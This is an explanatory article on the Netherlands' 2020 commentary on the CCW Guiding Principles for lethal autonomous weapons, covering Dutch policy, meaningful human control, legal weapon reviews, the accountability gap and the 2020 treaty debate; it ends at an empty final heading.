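# The Netherlands' 2020 commentary on the Guiding Principles for lethal autonomous weapons

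## The 11 principles, the request for commentaries and earlier Dutch policy

In September 2020 the Dutch government submitted a paper to an intergovernmental expert group in Geneva, explaining how it interprets and applies the 11 Guiding Principles on lethal autonomous weapons that the group had affirmed. An autonomous weapon system is, roughly, a weapon that selects and engages targets without further human action once someone has activated it, though states disagree on the exact definition. Lewis (2020), in *A Compilation of Materials Apparently Reflective of States' Views*, lists the paper as a "National commentary by the Kingdom of the Netherlands". It sets out Dutch policy, chiefly on human judgement and control, accountability and the legal review of weapons.

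### The CCW and the Guiding Principles

The Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) works under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty whose protocols ban or restrict particular weapons, such as blinding lasers and incendiary weapons. States began informal talks on autonomous weapons there in 2014, and the GGE has led the discussions since 2017. Its mandate is to explore and agree on possible recommendations. Every state party may take part, and other states, international organisations and campaign groups may attend.

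CCW decisions require consensus, as the Dutch government noted in a later letter to the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, so one delegation can keep a word out of a text. In 2019 most states spoke of "human control" over weapons, but the GGE dropped it as a stand-alone phrase from its final report because the United States insisted, according to *The group of governmental experts on lethal autonomous weapon systems*, a review of that year's talks that Peldán Carlsson and Boulanin wrote for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI).

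The Guiding Principles came out of this process. The GGE agreed on ten "possible" principles in 2018. A year later it dropped the word "possible" and added an eleventh, now letter (c), and the CCW states parties adopted the full list in November 2019. In plain terms:

- (a) International humanitarian law (IHL), the law of armed conflict, applies fully to all weapon systems, including lethal autonomous ones.
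- (b) People remain responsible for decisions on using weapons, across a weapon's whole life cycle, because nobody can transfer accountability to a machine.
- (c) Interaction between people and machines should ensure lawful use; how much, and of what kind, depends on factors such as the setting and the weapon's capabilities.
- (d) States must ensure accountability for developing, deploying and using new weapons, including through a responsible human chain of command.
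- (e) States that study, develop, acquire or adopt a new weapon must determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances.
- (f) States that develop or buy such weapons should consider physical security, hacking, proliferation and the risk that terrorists obtain them.
- (g) Risk assessment and mitigation belong in the design, development, testing and deployment of any weapon that uses these technologies.
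- (h) States should consider how the technologies might help them to comply with IHL and other legal obligations.
- (i) Policymakers should not describe or treat the technologies as if they were human.
- (j) Work in the CCW should not hamper peaceful uses of intelligent autonomous technology.
- (k) The CCW, which seeks a balance between military necessity and humanitarian considerations, is an appropriate forum for the issue.

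The principles are not legally binding. They are in an annex to the GGE's 2019 report rather than a protocol to the treaty, and the group affirmed them "without prejudice to the result of future discussions". Some restate duties that already bind states. Principle (e), for example, closely follows Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, which requires parties to that protocol to check the legality of every new weapon (a weapon review).

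The principles are least precise where states disagreed most. Under principle (c), human–machine interaction has to be sufficient for lawful use, but the delegations could not agree on what type or degree of control this requires at each stage of a weapon's life. A state explaining its own reading would have to specify that itself.

### The request for commentaries

The GGE had planned two sessions for 2020, on 22–26 June and 10–14 August, but the Covid-19 pandemic prevented the June session. To keep the discussion going, the chair, Ambassador Jānis Kārkliņš of Latvia, invited states to submit written positions on the principles and how they put them into practice at home, according to Bruun's *The group of governmental experts on lethal autonomous weapon systems* in SIPRI's review of 2020. The deadline was 1 August, and the invitation extended to civil society, according to *2020 CCW Group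 of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapon systems*, a page kept by Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament group that follows the talks.

The Dutch paper, which Lewis dates to September, missed that deadline. Italy and Israel were also late, with papers dated 31 August, as was the United States, with a paper dated 1 September.

By then Ljupčo Jivan Gjorgjinski of North Macedonia, who had led the GGE in 2019, had replaced Kārkliņš as chair. He introduced himself to delegations in a letter of 27 August and chaired the session of 21–25 September, which some delegates attended in Geneva and others online. Russia, which had argued for postponing everything until all delegations could meet in person, did not take part but did file a commentary. Organisers moved the second session to 2–6 November, then had to postpone it again. For much of 2020, the debate took place mainly through the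 written commentaries, and delegates had a chair's summary of their common ground when they met in September.

Counts of the submissions differ because they cover different things. Bruun counts 23 commentaries and working papers from 26 states parties, the Non-Aligned Movement (a large bloc of mostly developing countries) and civil society organisations. Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2020 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* lists 28 commentaries: 24 by single states, one joint paper by nine states, and one each from the Non-Aligned Movement, the International Committee of the Red Cross and the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. It lists three working papers separately, one from Germany and two from Brazil. With the joint paper's signatories included, the commentaries come from 31 individual states, five more than Bruun counts. Late submissions may explain part of the gap. The Netherlands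 is listed among the single states and did not join the joint paper, which its neighbours Belgium and Germany signed.

### The 2015 report and the wider loop

In November 2013, the Dutch government told parliament that its armed forces were not developing autonomous weapons and had no plans to do so. In April 2015, the ministers of foreign affairs and defence, Bert Koenders and Jeanine Hennis-Plasschaert, sought advice from two standing bodies: the Advisory Council on International Affairs (AIV), which advises government and parliament on foreign and defence policy, and the Advisory Committee on Issues of Public International Law (CAVV). Their joint report, *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (October 2015), supplied much of the vocabulary of later Dutch statements.

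The two bodies defined an autonomous weapon as one that selects and engages targets matching predefined criteria without human intervention, after a person has decided to deploy it knowing that nobody can stop the attack once it has begun. Few weapons meet the last condition. The Goalkeeper gun on Dutch frigates and the Patriot air-defence missile can select and engage incoming threats, but neither is an autonomous weapon under this definition because operators supervise them and can switch them off. The Israeli Harpy meets the definition because it flies a search pattern over a set area, attacks radar installations that fit its programming, and cannot be called back. Its operators know what type of target it will strike, but not which one.

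The AIV and CAVV conceded that systems like the Goalkeeper can engage targets too quickly for an operator to prevent a mistake, and that the operator may only be able to shut the system down afterwards. In such cases, the practical difference between these systems and a weapon without an off switch is smaller than a definition based on the power to intervene suggests.

Their most influential idea concerned the "loop". In the usual jargon a human is in, on or out of the loop according to his or her role when a weapon selects and engages a particular target. The AIV and CAVV called this the narrow loop. Around it they drew a wider loop, which takes in the whole process by which armed forces decide what to attack and with what. NATO divides that process into six phases:

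1. Commanders set the objectives of the operation.
2. Staff identify and rank targets, separating military objectives from the people and objects they may not attack.
3. They match the available weapons to the targets.
4. They estimate the likely harm to civilians, and the commander decides and assigns forces.
5. The unit plans and carries out the mission, and someone activates the weapon.
6. Staff assess the results, including any civilian harm and whether the operation complied with IHL.

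An autonomous weapon acts on its own only after activation in the fifth phase. By then, people have chosen the type of target, the area and the duration. On this view, people still decide to use force, but they do so when they deploy the weapon rather than when it fires.

The AIV and CAVV also located meaningful human control in the wider loop. They adopted a three-part description from the American analysts Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre: people make informed, conscious decisions about using a weapon; they know enough about the target, the weapon and the context to judge whether the attack is lawful; and the weapon has been realistically tested and its users properly trained. Someone who presses a button whenever a light comes on, knowing nothing else, does not exercise meaningful control.

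The AIV and CAVV preferred "control" to "judgement" as the standard, reasoning that control always includes judgement, while judgement can amount to mere supervision.

Others wanted a stricter test. The International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of academics, held that a commander should have full awareness of the target area and be able to call off the attack. The AIV and CAVV answered that soldiers have fought without perfect, real-time knowledge of their targets since the invention of the catapult. The British campaign group Article 36 (named after the treaty provision) wanted human control over each individual attack. This is a deeper disagreement, about whether a judgement made during planning still holds when the weapon strikes, as civilians may have entered the area in the meantime. Article 36 argued that the risk to them grows with the length of the operation, the size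 of the area, the breadth of the target description and the number of people and objects that might match it.

The AIV and CAVV repeated those four factors with apparent approval, and wrote that the interval between activation and attack calls for greater restraint. But none of their 11 recommendations limits duration or area. They left those limits to the commander, who must not deploy a weapon unsuited to the situation.

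They used the term "fully autonomous weapon" for a weapon outside even the wider loop, which would run the entire targeting process by itself, from formulating the military objective to choosing the time and place of deployment. They thought it unlikely that anyone would build one within the next few decades, and could not see why a state would want to.

They also advised against a moratorium, because much of the technology is civilian, states had not agreed what a moratorium would cover, and only five countries had supported one at the CCW meeting in April 2015. They saw no need for new law either. They thought meaningful human control already followed from existing rules and practice, and that states could clarify it in a non-binding interpretative guide. They recommended that the government review the advice after five years, and the government later requested the update that became AIV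 and CAVV's *Autonomous weapon systems* (2021).

### From advice to policy, 2016–2019

The government accepted almost all of this. In their letter to parliament of 4 March, *Brief van de ministers van Buitenlandse Zaken en van Defensie*, Koenders and Hennis-Plasschaert (2016) endorsed the definition, the concept of meaningful human control and the conclusion that it required no new rules. They promised to propose the interpretative guide at the next CCW meeting. They also rejected the development and use of fully autonomous weapons in advance. A state must be able to ensure that any weapon it deploys complies with international law. Zwanenburg and Van Amstel (2017), in *The Netherlands*, summarise the government's reasoning that this would not be possible with a fully autonomous weapon.

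That rejection was less firm than it sounds. The ministers said that no such weapon existed, and they agreed with their advisers that a moratorium was not feasible. They still accepted weapons like the Harpy, which selects and attacks targets and cannot be recalled, as long as people controlled the wider process.

Dutch diplomats took the same position at the GGE in 2019. In the Government of the Netherlands' *Statement of the Netherlands* (2019), Reint Vogelaar of the Dutch mission in Geneva told the group that "the existing legal framework suffices". He argued that existing law is enough to ensure compliance and assign accountability as long as armed forces deploy autonomous weapons under meaningful human control and through the targeting process, which allows people to apply the IHL rules of distinction, proportionality and precautions.

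Vogelaar also called for wider use of weapon reviews and more openness about their results. He explained that Dutch reviews draw on legal, operational, technical, medical and political expertise and need the minister's final approval. When the defence ministry informs parliament that it is buying a weapon with autonomous functions, it reports the review's findings on meaningful human control.

The statement's cover page is dated 26 April 2019, almost certainly a mistake for 26 March. Peldán Carlsson and Boulanin place the other statements on the same agenda item in a session of 25–29 March. Lewis's list also gives the April date, but the linked file's name contains "26March", and the Dutch statement on the last item of that agenda is dated 27 March.

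Parliament meanwhile appeared to want more than existing law. On 24 April 2019 the lower-house member Sven Koopmans and seven colleagues tabled a motion, which the house adopted. In *Motie van het lid Koopmans c.s*, Koopmans (2019) argued that technology was producing weapons that were cheaper and easier to make, could kill on an unprecedented scale, and were not covered by existing non-proliferation treaties. Koopmans, Van Helvert and colleagues (2019) therefore called on the government to work with like-minded countries, "practically and realistically", for the broadest and most far-reaching treaty possible, or other binding international rules, on "new potential weapons of mass destruction".

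The motion's text does not mention autonomous weapons, but the debate around it linked the two. The house's foreign affairs committee had held a round table on "drones and killer robots" in January, and the foreign minister referred to it in a letter to the Tweede Kamer (2019). In later written questions, members of the Tweede Kamer (2019) gave drones and killer robots as examples of what the motion covered, and asked how the government was following it up in the GGE. The motion was not a demand for a treaty on autonomous weapons as such, though some members plainly hoped for one.

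In the *Brief van de minister van Buitenlandse Zaken* of 20 September, the foreign minister told the Tweede Kamer (2019) how he was carrying out the motion. He said that existing international law was sufficient for the time being, that the technologies were too diverse for one general treaty, and that extra rules might obstruct useful civilian work. In its answers to written questions, the government told the Tweede Kamer (2019) that it was reluctant to label new technologies in general as weapons of mass destruction. It also repeated that fully autonomous weapons conflict with international law because meaningful human control over them is impossible.

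This was still the official line when the Netherlands wrote its commentary, but the government was becoming less certain about existing law. In October 2020 it acknowledged to the Tweede Kamer (2020) that new weapon technologies might raise questions about how international law applies and how states comply with it. It had arranged a meeting of legal experts with the Asser Institute, a research centre for international law in The Hague, for 11 November to examine whether the law had gaps and how states might close them.

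## What the Dutch commentary says

The Dutch government finished its commentary before the GGE session in September 2020. Lewis lists the commentary in a compilation whose research ended early that month, before the session began.

Minor (2020), in *'Autonomous' Weapons*, a policy paper for the campaign group Article 36, searched the year's 30 commentaries and working papers for material that could support a treaty. She cites the Dutch commentary on three points but does not summarise it. The points are what users must understand about a weapon, how the necessary control varies, and how far the use of force may move away from the legal judgement behind it. All three concern human control and so are closest to principle (c). She warns that citing a state does not mean it supports her proposals, and most of her lists of countries are only examples, so a state's absence from one proves little.

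### Human control

Minor writes that the Netherlands, Austria and Germany explicitly linked users' understanding of a weapon to compliance with the law. The legal reason for such a link is that IHL requires people planning an attack to distinguish military objectives from civilians, weigh expected civilian harm against military advantage, and take precautions. They can do none of this without some idea of what the weapon will do.

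Autonomous weapons make that harder to predict. According to Minor, such a weapon applies force when its sensors detect something that matches a "target profile", a set of characteristics stored in the system. The user therefore does not know in advance exactly what the weapon will strike, or when and where. A commander who uses a weapon to find armoured vehicles by their shape and heat needs to know what else might match, such as a bus or a tractor, before estimating the danger to civilians.

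Gjorgjinski, the chair, proposed a standard for how much a commander must understand in his summary of the September session, which also drew on the written submissions. According to the summary, as quoted by Human Rights Watch (2021), operators need "sufficient knowledge and understanding of a system" to trust it to work as planned in the attack at hand. This would arguably not require an officer to follow the software's inner workings, but it would require more than a general assurance that the weapon is reliable, because the test applies to each attack. The wording is the chair's, and the Netherlands may have put the point differently.

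Minor also lists the Netherlands, with Finland, Germany, Israel, Japan, Sweden and Switzerland, among the states that accepted that the necessary level of control might vary with the weapon and the context. A gun that shoots down missiles over open sea has a narrow class of targets and few civilians nearby. It could become useless under a rule strict enough for a weapon that searches a populated district for several hours for a wider range of targets.

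This position adds little to principle (c), which already makes the form of human–machine interaction depend on such factors. A government that wants light supervision can accept the position as easily as one that wants close supervision. Bruun reports that by September states generally agreed that human control depends heavily on context. Minor would address the vagueness by discussing control over individual attacks, as France did in its commentary, rather than the properties of weapons in general.

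Minor's remaining citation could matter more, but it is also the most tentative. At least 14 commentaries mentioned limits on how long a weapon may operate or over what area. Minor thought some of them "could be read as implying" that such limits may be necessary to keep the use of force close enough to a legal judgement. In a note, she added that passages in the Dutch commentary and in the joint paper by nine states "could suggest such a reading".

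A legal judgement can go out of date. If a weapon searches for six hours, a road that was empty at the start may later be full of people leaving a town. Limits on time or area restrict how much the facts can change before the weapon strikes. The Dutch advisory bodies recognised this problem in 2015 but left the limits to the commander. If Minor is right, the government had since moved towards treating these limits as a condition of lawful use. Her evidence is thin, though. She hedges this reading twice, and she had reason to look for support because her organisation had long wanted human control over each attack.

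Minor's citations also do not show which term the Netherlands used for the human role, because "human control" is her own phrase for what many states described in different words. States disagreed over the term in 2020. Bruun records that Brazil and a group of mostly European states preferred "human control", while the United Kingdom and the United States favoured "human–machine teaming".

She reports broad agreement that people should exercise control throughout a weapon's life cycle, as a process rather than a single action. This fits the Dutch idea of the wider loop, but states could accept the life-cycle view without agreeing that control during planning is enough.

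### Responsibility, accountability and the other principles

Minor organised her paper around the parts of a possible treaty, and does not cite the Netherlands on human responsibility (b), the chain of command (d) or weapon reviews (e). For those principles the main guide to the commentaries as a group is a paper that Kārkliņš, the outgoing chair, published before the September session. He identified six points that recurred in states' written contributions, which Bruun lists:

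- IHL applies to lethal autonomous weapons and regulates their use.
- The Guiding Principles apply throughout a weapon's life cycle.
- States need to do more work on the type and extent of human involvement or control that the law requires.
- States need national measures to ensure that they can use these weapons lawfully.
- Weapon reviews must pay particular attention to the unique characteristics of the technology.
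- The CCW remains the appropriate framework for the work.

These are the chair's findings about the whole set of papers, so they show where the principles had produced agreement but not what any one government wrote. Principles (a) and (k), on the application of IHL and the role of the CCW, correspond directly to items on the list. Principles (f), on safeguards against hacking and proliferation, (h), on possible benefits for compliance, (i), on not treating machines as human, and (j), on protecting peaceful technology, have no item of their own.

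Accountability is missing from the list too, even though two of the 11 principles deal with it. Bruun counts preventing an "accountability gap" among the year's most divisive issues. Such a gap arises when an autonomous weapon causes unlawful harm and no person is clearly answerable, perhaps because the commander could not have foreseen it and the developer had no part in the attack. States could agree with principle (b) that people remain responsible but disagree about which people. At the September session, Brazil, Germany, the United States and others suggested considering the accountability of designers and developers.

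Bruun's account of the session also gives two Dutch views on the group's work, without tying either to the commentary. The Netherlands said that the GGE had made the least progress on a common understanding of concepts. It was also among the states that disputed the call by Austria, Chile and others to begin treaty negotiations. The lack of shared concepts mattered for Dutch policy because the government accepted some autonomous weapons but rejected "fully autonomous" ones, and needed other states to recognise the distinction.

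### How the Netherlands reviews new weapons

The Dutch procedure behind principle (e) is much better documented. The defence ministry's head of international law presented it on 21 September 2020, the day the GGE session opened. In *Article 36 Reviews*, Boddens Hosang (2020) described a system that covers all kinds of weapons and divides the work between two bodies.

| | Working group | Advisory Commission |
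|---|---|---|
| Chair | Directorate of Legal Affairs | Chief of Defence, the head of the armed forces |
| Other members | The armed services, the defence healthcare organisation, the policy directorate, the ammunition service and the operational readiness division | The director of legal affairs (deputy chair), the director-general for policy, the defence medical adviser and the working group's chair (secretary) |
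| Role | Prepares the draft review | Agrees the review and advises the minister |
| Decisions | By consensus | By consensus |

The commission is the older part of Dutch practice. The Netherlands set it up in 1978, a year after Additional Protocol I was adopted, as Boddens Hosang explains in the *AWS Legal Review Series* (2024), published by the Lieber Institute at the US military academy at West Point. Its full name is the Advisory Commission on International Law and Conventional Weapons Use. The ministry added "conventional" to match a declaration the Netherlands made when it ratified the protocol.

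A review proceeds as follows, according to Boddens Hosang:

1. The working group's chair receives a request for a review or decides to start one without a request.
2. The reviewers collect information from manufacturers, other states, academic publications and test data.
3. They prepare a first draft, and specialists contribute their expertise.
4. The working group considers the draft and reaches a decision by consensus.
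5. The draft goes to the Advisory Commission, mainly through an electronic system. Once the members agree, the Chief of Defence approves it.
6. The commission advises the minister of defence, and its secretary carries out the follow-up on behalf of the Chief of Defence.

Under the consensus rule, the medical adviser and the policy officials have as much power to hold up a review as the lawyers do. The procedure also identifies which officials are accountable for the conclusion that a weapon is lawful, which is part of what principle (d) requires, but not who is accountable for a particular strike. The officer who chairs the commission also leads the forces that will use the weapon. Boddens Hosang included "independence and integrity" in his list of challenges and experiences, though his slides do not explain why.

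The ministry defines "new" broadly and reviews every means or method of warfare introduced after 2000, as well as every modification that alters a weapon's effect on the target. Means include all weapons and ammunition: devices intended to cause harm or damage, devices intended to use force on or restrain someone, and anything intended to be launched, fired or otherwise discharged at a target. Methods are ways of fighting, which the ministry distinguishes from military doctrine and from one-off legal advice. By September 2020 it had reviewed only one method, cyber operations.

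Reviewers do not examine platforms, such as vehicles or aircraft, in isolation. The justice ministry handles weapons for domestic law enforcement, in close coordination with the working group.

Under this scope, the ministry would have to review a missile that selects its own targets, since it is plainly a weapon. It is less clear whether the ministry would have to review a software update that changes which objects an existing missile selects but not its warhead or the damage it does. That depends on how reviewers read the phrase "alters the effect on the target". A narrow reading would exclude changes to target selection, which matter most for an autonomous weapon.

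According to Boddens Hosang, the legal standard includes international human rights law and specific treaties, such as arms control agreements, as well as IHL. Reviewers also consider environmental effects and the political and public relations aspects of a weapon. Another part of the ministry checks the health and safety of the people who operate it.

The presentation includes no separate test for autonomous weapons. Dutch diplomats had said in 2019 that reviews of weapons with autonomous functions produced findings on meaningful human control, but the presentation gives no criteria for those findings.

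He lists several practical difficulties, including deciding when to review, making the reviewers known and building a network of contacts, obtaining data, and making sure that someone implements the result. The first two are probably connected, since a legal office that learns of a purchase late has less chance to influence it. His later article for the Lieber Institute helps explain why data is hard to obtain. Manufacturers treat some technical information as commercially confidential, and other governments may restrict what a buyer can disclose, as the United States does through its arms export rules.

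A review also deals with the weapon itself rather than its deployment in a particular operation, which limits what it can contribute to human control. If the necessary control varies with the context, a review before purchase can identify circumstances in which use would be unlawful, but the commander still has to judge whether three hours over a particular town is too long.

### Sharing reviews with other states

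The Netherlands had promoted weapon reviews at the GGE since the group's first year. In November 2017 it submitted a working paper with Switzerland, *Weapons Review Mechanisms*. According to Boddens Hosang's article for the Lieber Institute, the paper explained how national reviews work and what benefits they bring, and encouraged states to share their experience, as the International Committee of the Red Cross had done in 2003. The Netherlands repeated the message and made a general call for transparency in 2020, at an online seminar hosted by the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs.

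The Netherlands was slower to change its own practice. When it submitted the 2017 paper, it was willing to discuss the commission's work with other governments but did not publish the commission's opinions, which officials regarded as sensitive because they contained operational and commercial information. In 2019 the commission advised the minister to have all its past opinions checked for possible release. In 2020, after that check, the minister received advice to publish almost all of them, redacted where necessary, and to publish new ones whenever possible. The opinions have since been available in Dutch on the government's website.

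International law does not require any of this, and Boddens Hosang accepts that some details must stay secret. The ministry can black out passages, put classified information in a separate annex, or show a document to members of parliament in confidence. He argues that publication gives states without a review procedure an example to follow and helps states reviewing the same product compare results, although each must still complete its own review.

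Bruun reports that at the September 2020 session, Chile and Switzerland also called for states to share more information, and drew attention to the lack of transparency around national reviews and the technical difficulty of reviewing autonomous weapons.

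## Where other states and critics disagreed in 2020

Most objections to the Dutch position concerned what happens once a lawful weapon is in service. States and campaigners disagreed about how much control people keep after launch, who is responsible for an unlawful death, and whether these questions required a treaty.

### Is control during planning enough?

The Dutch answer rested on the wider loop, in which people exercise control by planning the attack and choosing the weapon. Roorda (2015) had already given the fullest defence of this position in *NATO's Targeting Process*, arguing that no rule of IHL requires a weapon to tell soldiers from civilians or to weigh proportionality by itself. The legality of an attack depends on its effects, so a weapon that can barely tell a tank from a lorry may be lawful in a desert where there are no lorries.

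Roorda looked for the moment after which nobody can influence the direct violent effects. For a sniper, this is the pull of the trigger. For a cruise missile that operators can reprogram in flight, it is when reprogramming stops being feasible. For a platform that searches an area for enemy tanks, it is the launch, even though the platform fires later. Whoever makes the decision at that moment has to consider the current situation, how it may change before the weapon strikes, how the weapon will behave, how accurate the intelligence is, and what the orders and the law require. A commander who is not convinced should cancel the attack or return to planning, which offers many ways to reduce the uncertainty, such as choosing a smaller area, a shorter operation or a narrower class of targets, or warning civilians.

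Ekelhof (2018), in *Lifting the Fog of Targeting*, also focused on the targeting process. The Dutch ministries of defence and foreign affairs commissioned her research, for which she spoke to more than fifty military practitioners and took part in targeting courses and wargames. She explained that target selection begins before the formal process, when NATO's governing council approves broad sets of targets. Staff then narrow these down in stages, so studying only the weapon misses most of the decisions.

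But in the wider view there are also more places where people can lose control. Ekelhof wrote that intelligence staff arguably do 85 to 90 per cent of targeting, and that armed forces were starting to use software to sort and label what those staff see. A program that filters the drone footage an analyst sees influences the choice of targets long before anyone approves an attack. She warned that careless use of such technology could lead to "an unacceptable loss of human control". Her work supports the Dutch view of where to look for human control, but does not show that people will always have it there.

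Amoroso and Tamburrini made the most direct criticism of the Dutch approach, calling it "overly permissive" in *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems "Meaningful"?*, a report for the International Committee for Robot Arms Control. They conceded that it has some relevance to deliberate targeting, in which staff already know of a target and its location, but argued that it helps little with dynamic targeting, in which forces attack targets that turn up during the operation. If a weapon acts alone among civilians after launch, the state still owes those civilians a duty of care, but its soldiers can no longer do anything to fulfil it. They also quoted a 2019 complaint by the International Committee of the Red Cross that control in the wider loop does not "adequately capture the requirement for human control under IHL".

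They did not want one strict rule for every weapon either, since that could outlaw rocket defences such as Israel's Iron Dome. They proposed that a person should normally choose each target, with or without suggestions from a program, and that states could agree on exceptions for particular weapons and settings. For a system that defends an occupied base or vehicle, a person might only need to supervise and be able to veto attacks. No exception would cover a weapon that selects and attacks targets without any human involvement after activation.

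A hypothetical case shows how the two sides differ. A commander wants to launch a munition that will circle over a ten-by-ten-kilometre area for two hours, attack any radar whose signal matches one on its stored list, and accept no orders after launch. Surveillance shows no civilians near the likely radar sites. Forty minutes later, families fleeing a nearby town stop to rest beside one of the radars.

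On Roorda's account, the launch is the decision that matters, and the commander should have asked beforehand whether people might enter the area during the two-hour search. If the town was under attack, it was foreseeable that people would flee, and the commander should have cut the search to perhaps twenty minutes, drawn a smaller area, or called it off. If nothing suggested that people would enter the area, the launch was lawful despite the later deaths. The AIV and CAVV set a stricter standard in 2015. They would permit deployment only where it is "almost certain" that the weapon will not violate IHL, which on a strict reading would rule out a two-hour search this close to an inhabited town.

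The *U.S. Commentaries on the Guiding Principles* (2020) accepts weapons that strike targets their operators did not know about at activation. The commander would have to estimate how many civilians will be in the area while the weapon operates and take feasible precautions, which may include warnings, monitoring, and self-destruct or self-deactivation mechanisms. Monitoring would not save the families here, because nobody can recall the munition, but they would be saved by a timer that ended the search after half an hour.

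Amoroso and Tamburrini would not allow the launch in this form. Because the munition loiters, they would want a person to choose each radar. If staff had mapped the radars in advance, a program could select them, but a person would still have to approve each strike and might notice the families. Either arrangement needs a data link, which the enemy can jam.

The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Commentary for the Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2020) is less restrictive than might be expected. It lists limits on duration, area and types of target among the components of human control, along with an operator's ability to intervene after activation. None is sufficient alone, and the campaign left open which a treaty should require. Its proposed ban on weapons that target people would not apply to the munition, which targets radars.

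For long searches, the critics have the better argument. IHL requires attackers to suspend or cancel an attack if it becomes clear that the target is not lawful or the civilian harm would be excessive, as the AIV and CAVV themselves wrote. Nobody can recall an artillery shell either, but it lands within a minute or two, so the facts have little time to change. Roorda's answer is to shorten the search. If the search is short enough, the two sides nearly agree in practice, but he does not say when a commander must shorten it.

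### Does autonomy leave an accountability gap?

Suppose the munition destroys the radar and kills the families. *Mind the Gap* (2015), published jointly by Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's human rights clinic, examined who could be held to account for such deaths. On its release, Human Rights Watch (2015) warned that programmers, manufacturers and military personnel could all escape liability. Harvard Law School described the consequences as no deterrence of future crimes and no retribution for victims.

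Amoroso and Tamburrini explain how an attack by an autonomous weapon may leave nobody criminally liable, even when it would be a crime if a soldier had chosen the target. To convict someone of a war crime, a court must find intent, knowledge or recklessness. Everyone involved, from the software engineer to the officer who conducted the weapon review, can point to their limited role and to a complex machine that behaved unpredictably.

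The AIV and CAVV had answered this argument in 2015. They reasoned that someone always decides to deploy the weapon, so accountability shifts to that earlier decision. It falls on the commander and potentially on the person who activates the weapon. A commander cannot use the delay between activation and attack as an excuse. Under Dutch criminal law, a commander is liable for knowingly accepting a substantial risk that a deployment will result in a war crime, for example by using the weapon in a type of situation it was not designed for or leaving it to badly trained operators. A commander who had read reports of people leaving the town would have difficulty claiming that the outcome was unexpected.

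They admitted several weaknesses in this position:

- The statute of the International Criminal Court requires intent and knowledge, and most scholars think that excludes this kind of recklessness. If they are right, there is a gap at the court, though national courts could still act.
- Commanders can be liable for failing to prevent or punish crimes by their subordinates, but a machine is not a subordinate and nobody can punish it.
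- Individual victims would often struggle to sue a foreign state.

Part of the disagreement was over the meaning of "fully autonomous". Human Rights Watch used the term for any machine that selects and destroys targets without further human intervention, which includes the munition in the example. The AIV and CAVV reserved it for machines outside even the wider loop, and thought a true accountability gap could arise only with such machines.

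Definitions do not settle the case in which the commander had no reason to expect the families. The US commentary says that unintended harm from accidents or malfunctions is not "a violation of IHL as such", and that a decision must be judged on what the decision-maker knew at the time. The AIV and CAVV thought malfunctions in autonomous weapons were not fundamentally different from those in other weapons, but granted that the risk grows as systems become more complex and more closely linked. This reply is fair in principle but weaker on the scale of the problem. If these weapons cause more deaths that nobody could foresee, moving responsibility to the commander achieves little, because in those cases the commander has done nothing wrong.

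This helps to explain why Brazil, Germany and the United States suggested that the GGE also consider designers and developers. The United States gave the most detail, listing designers, developers, procurement officials, commanders and operators in its commentary and holding each responsible for "his or her decisions governed by IHL". An officer who authorises a deployment plainly makes such a decision, but it is much less clear that a civilian engineer does when writing recognition software years before a war.

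Bruun reports that Germany and the United States also proposed rigorous testing and training of users. The US commentary adds procedures for reporting and investigating possible violations. The AIV and CAVV had also noted that an autonomous weapon could carry a device to record data for later investigation. Such measures make it easier to find out who did what, but do not make a blameless person liable. For cases where no individual is to blame, the United States pointed to state responsibility, under which a state answers for everything its armed forces do with these weapons. A claim against a state may bring redress but does not meet Human Rights Watch's demand for personal accountability.

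Ekelhof took a middle position. She expected responsibilities to shift, possibly towards superiors and developers, but warned of "a lack of accountability" if armed forces did not consider the effects before introducing the technology.

### Were the principles ready to use?

According to Bruun, Finland and France thought that states could already apply the Guiding Principles at home, while the Non-Aligned Movement wanted more work on them. Article 36 (2019) had noted that France and Germany were already presenting the principles as "11 Principles on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems" under a political declaration.

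The United States treated the principles as a foundation for detailed guidance under existing law. Its commentary calls them "a cohesive framework" and proposes conclusions or good practices for the GGE to consider under most of them. At the September session, it asked for more focused discussion among legal experts (*Agenda item 5(a)*, 2020) and a fuller catalogue of risks and ways to reduce them (*Agenda item 5(e)*, 2020). It opposed a treaty because of the technology's benefits, arguing that autonomous functions can make a weapon more accurate and that armed forces have used them for decades. Australia, India, Israel and the United Kingdom joined it in calling a binding instrument counterproductive.

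The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of 160 non-governmental organisations, said the principles were "never supposed to be an end in themselves". It quoted Article 36's description of principle (c) as "a placeholder for more substantial work elsewhere". It proposed a treaty with three parts: a general obligation to maintain meaningful human control over the use of force; a ban on weapons that by their nature prevent such control, possibly extended to weapons that target people; and duties to keep control over all other weapons that select and engage targets. This partly answers the American objection, because a weapon with useful autonomous functions could remain legal under the third part.

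The Non-Aligned Movement also wanted a legally binding instrument, and in its commentary it mentioned a need for "prohibitions and regulations". Its members warned of arms races, hacking and the weapons spreading to armed groups.

The joint commentary came from Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Chile, Germany, Ireland, Luxembourg, Mexico and New Zealand. (Reaching Critical Will's list misspells Austria as "Austrialia", which could be mistaken for Australia, a state that opposed a treaty.) Minor writes that the nine acknowledged the potential value of combining prohibitions with positive obligations, much as the campaign did. They also brought up limits on types of target and discussed the need for "reliability and predictability" in how a weapon identifies, selects and engages targets. Signing the paper did not necessarily mean that a state wanted immediate negotiations. Of the nine, Bruun names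 only Austria and Chile as calling for them in September, though her lists give only examples.

Human Rights Watch records that by then the supporters of a binding instrument included states from Africa, Asia, Europe, the Middle East and Latin America. Austria, Chile and Costa Rica argued that time was short and treaty negotiations should begin. The Netherlands disagreed, as did France, India, Israel, Japan and the United States.

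The Dutch objection to a binding instrument was probably narrower than the American one. Bruun does not name the Netherlands among the states that called such an instrument counterproductive, and a year earlier the Dutch foreign minister had said only that existing law was sufficient for the time being. The Dutch also complained about a lack of shared concepts, which was another reason to wait, because states would find it hard to ban something they could not define. Minor argued that states could start anyway with the broad class of weapons that use target profiles, which covers every definition in use at the CCW, and then decide which parts of that class to prohibit.

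### The chair's common ground and Article 36's reading

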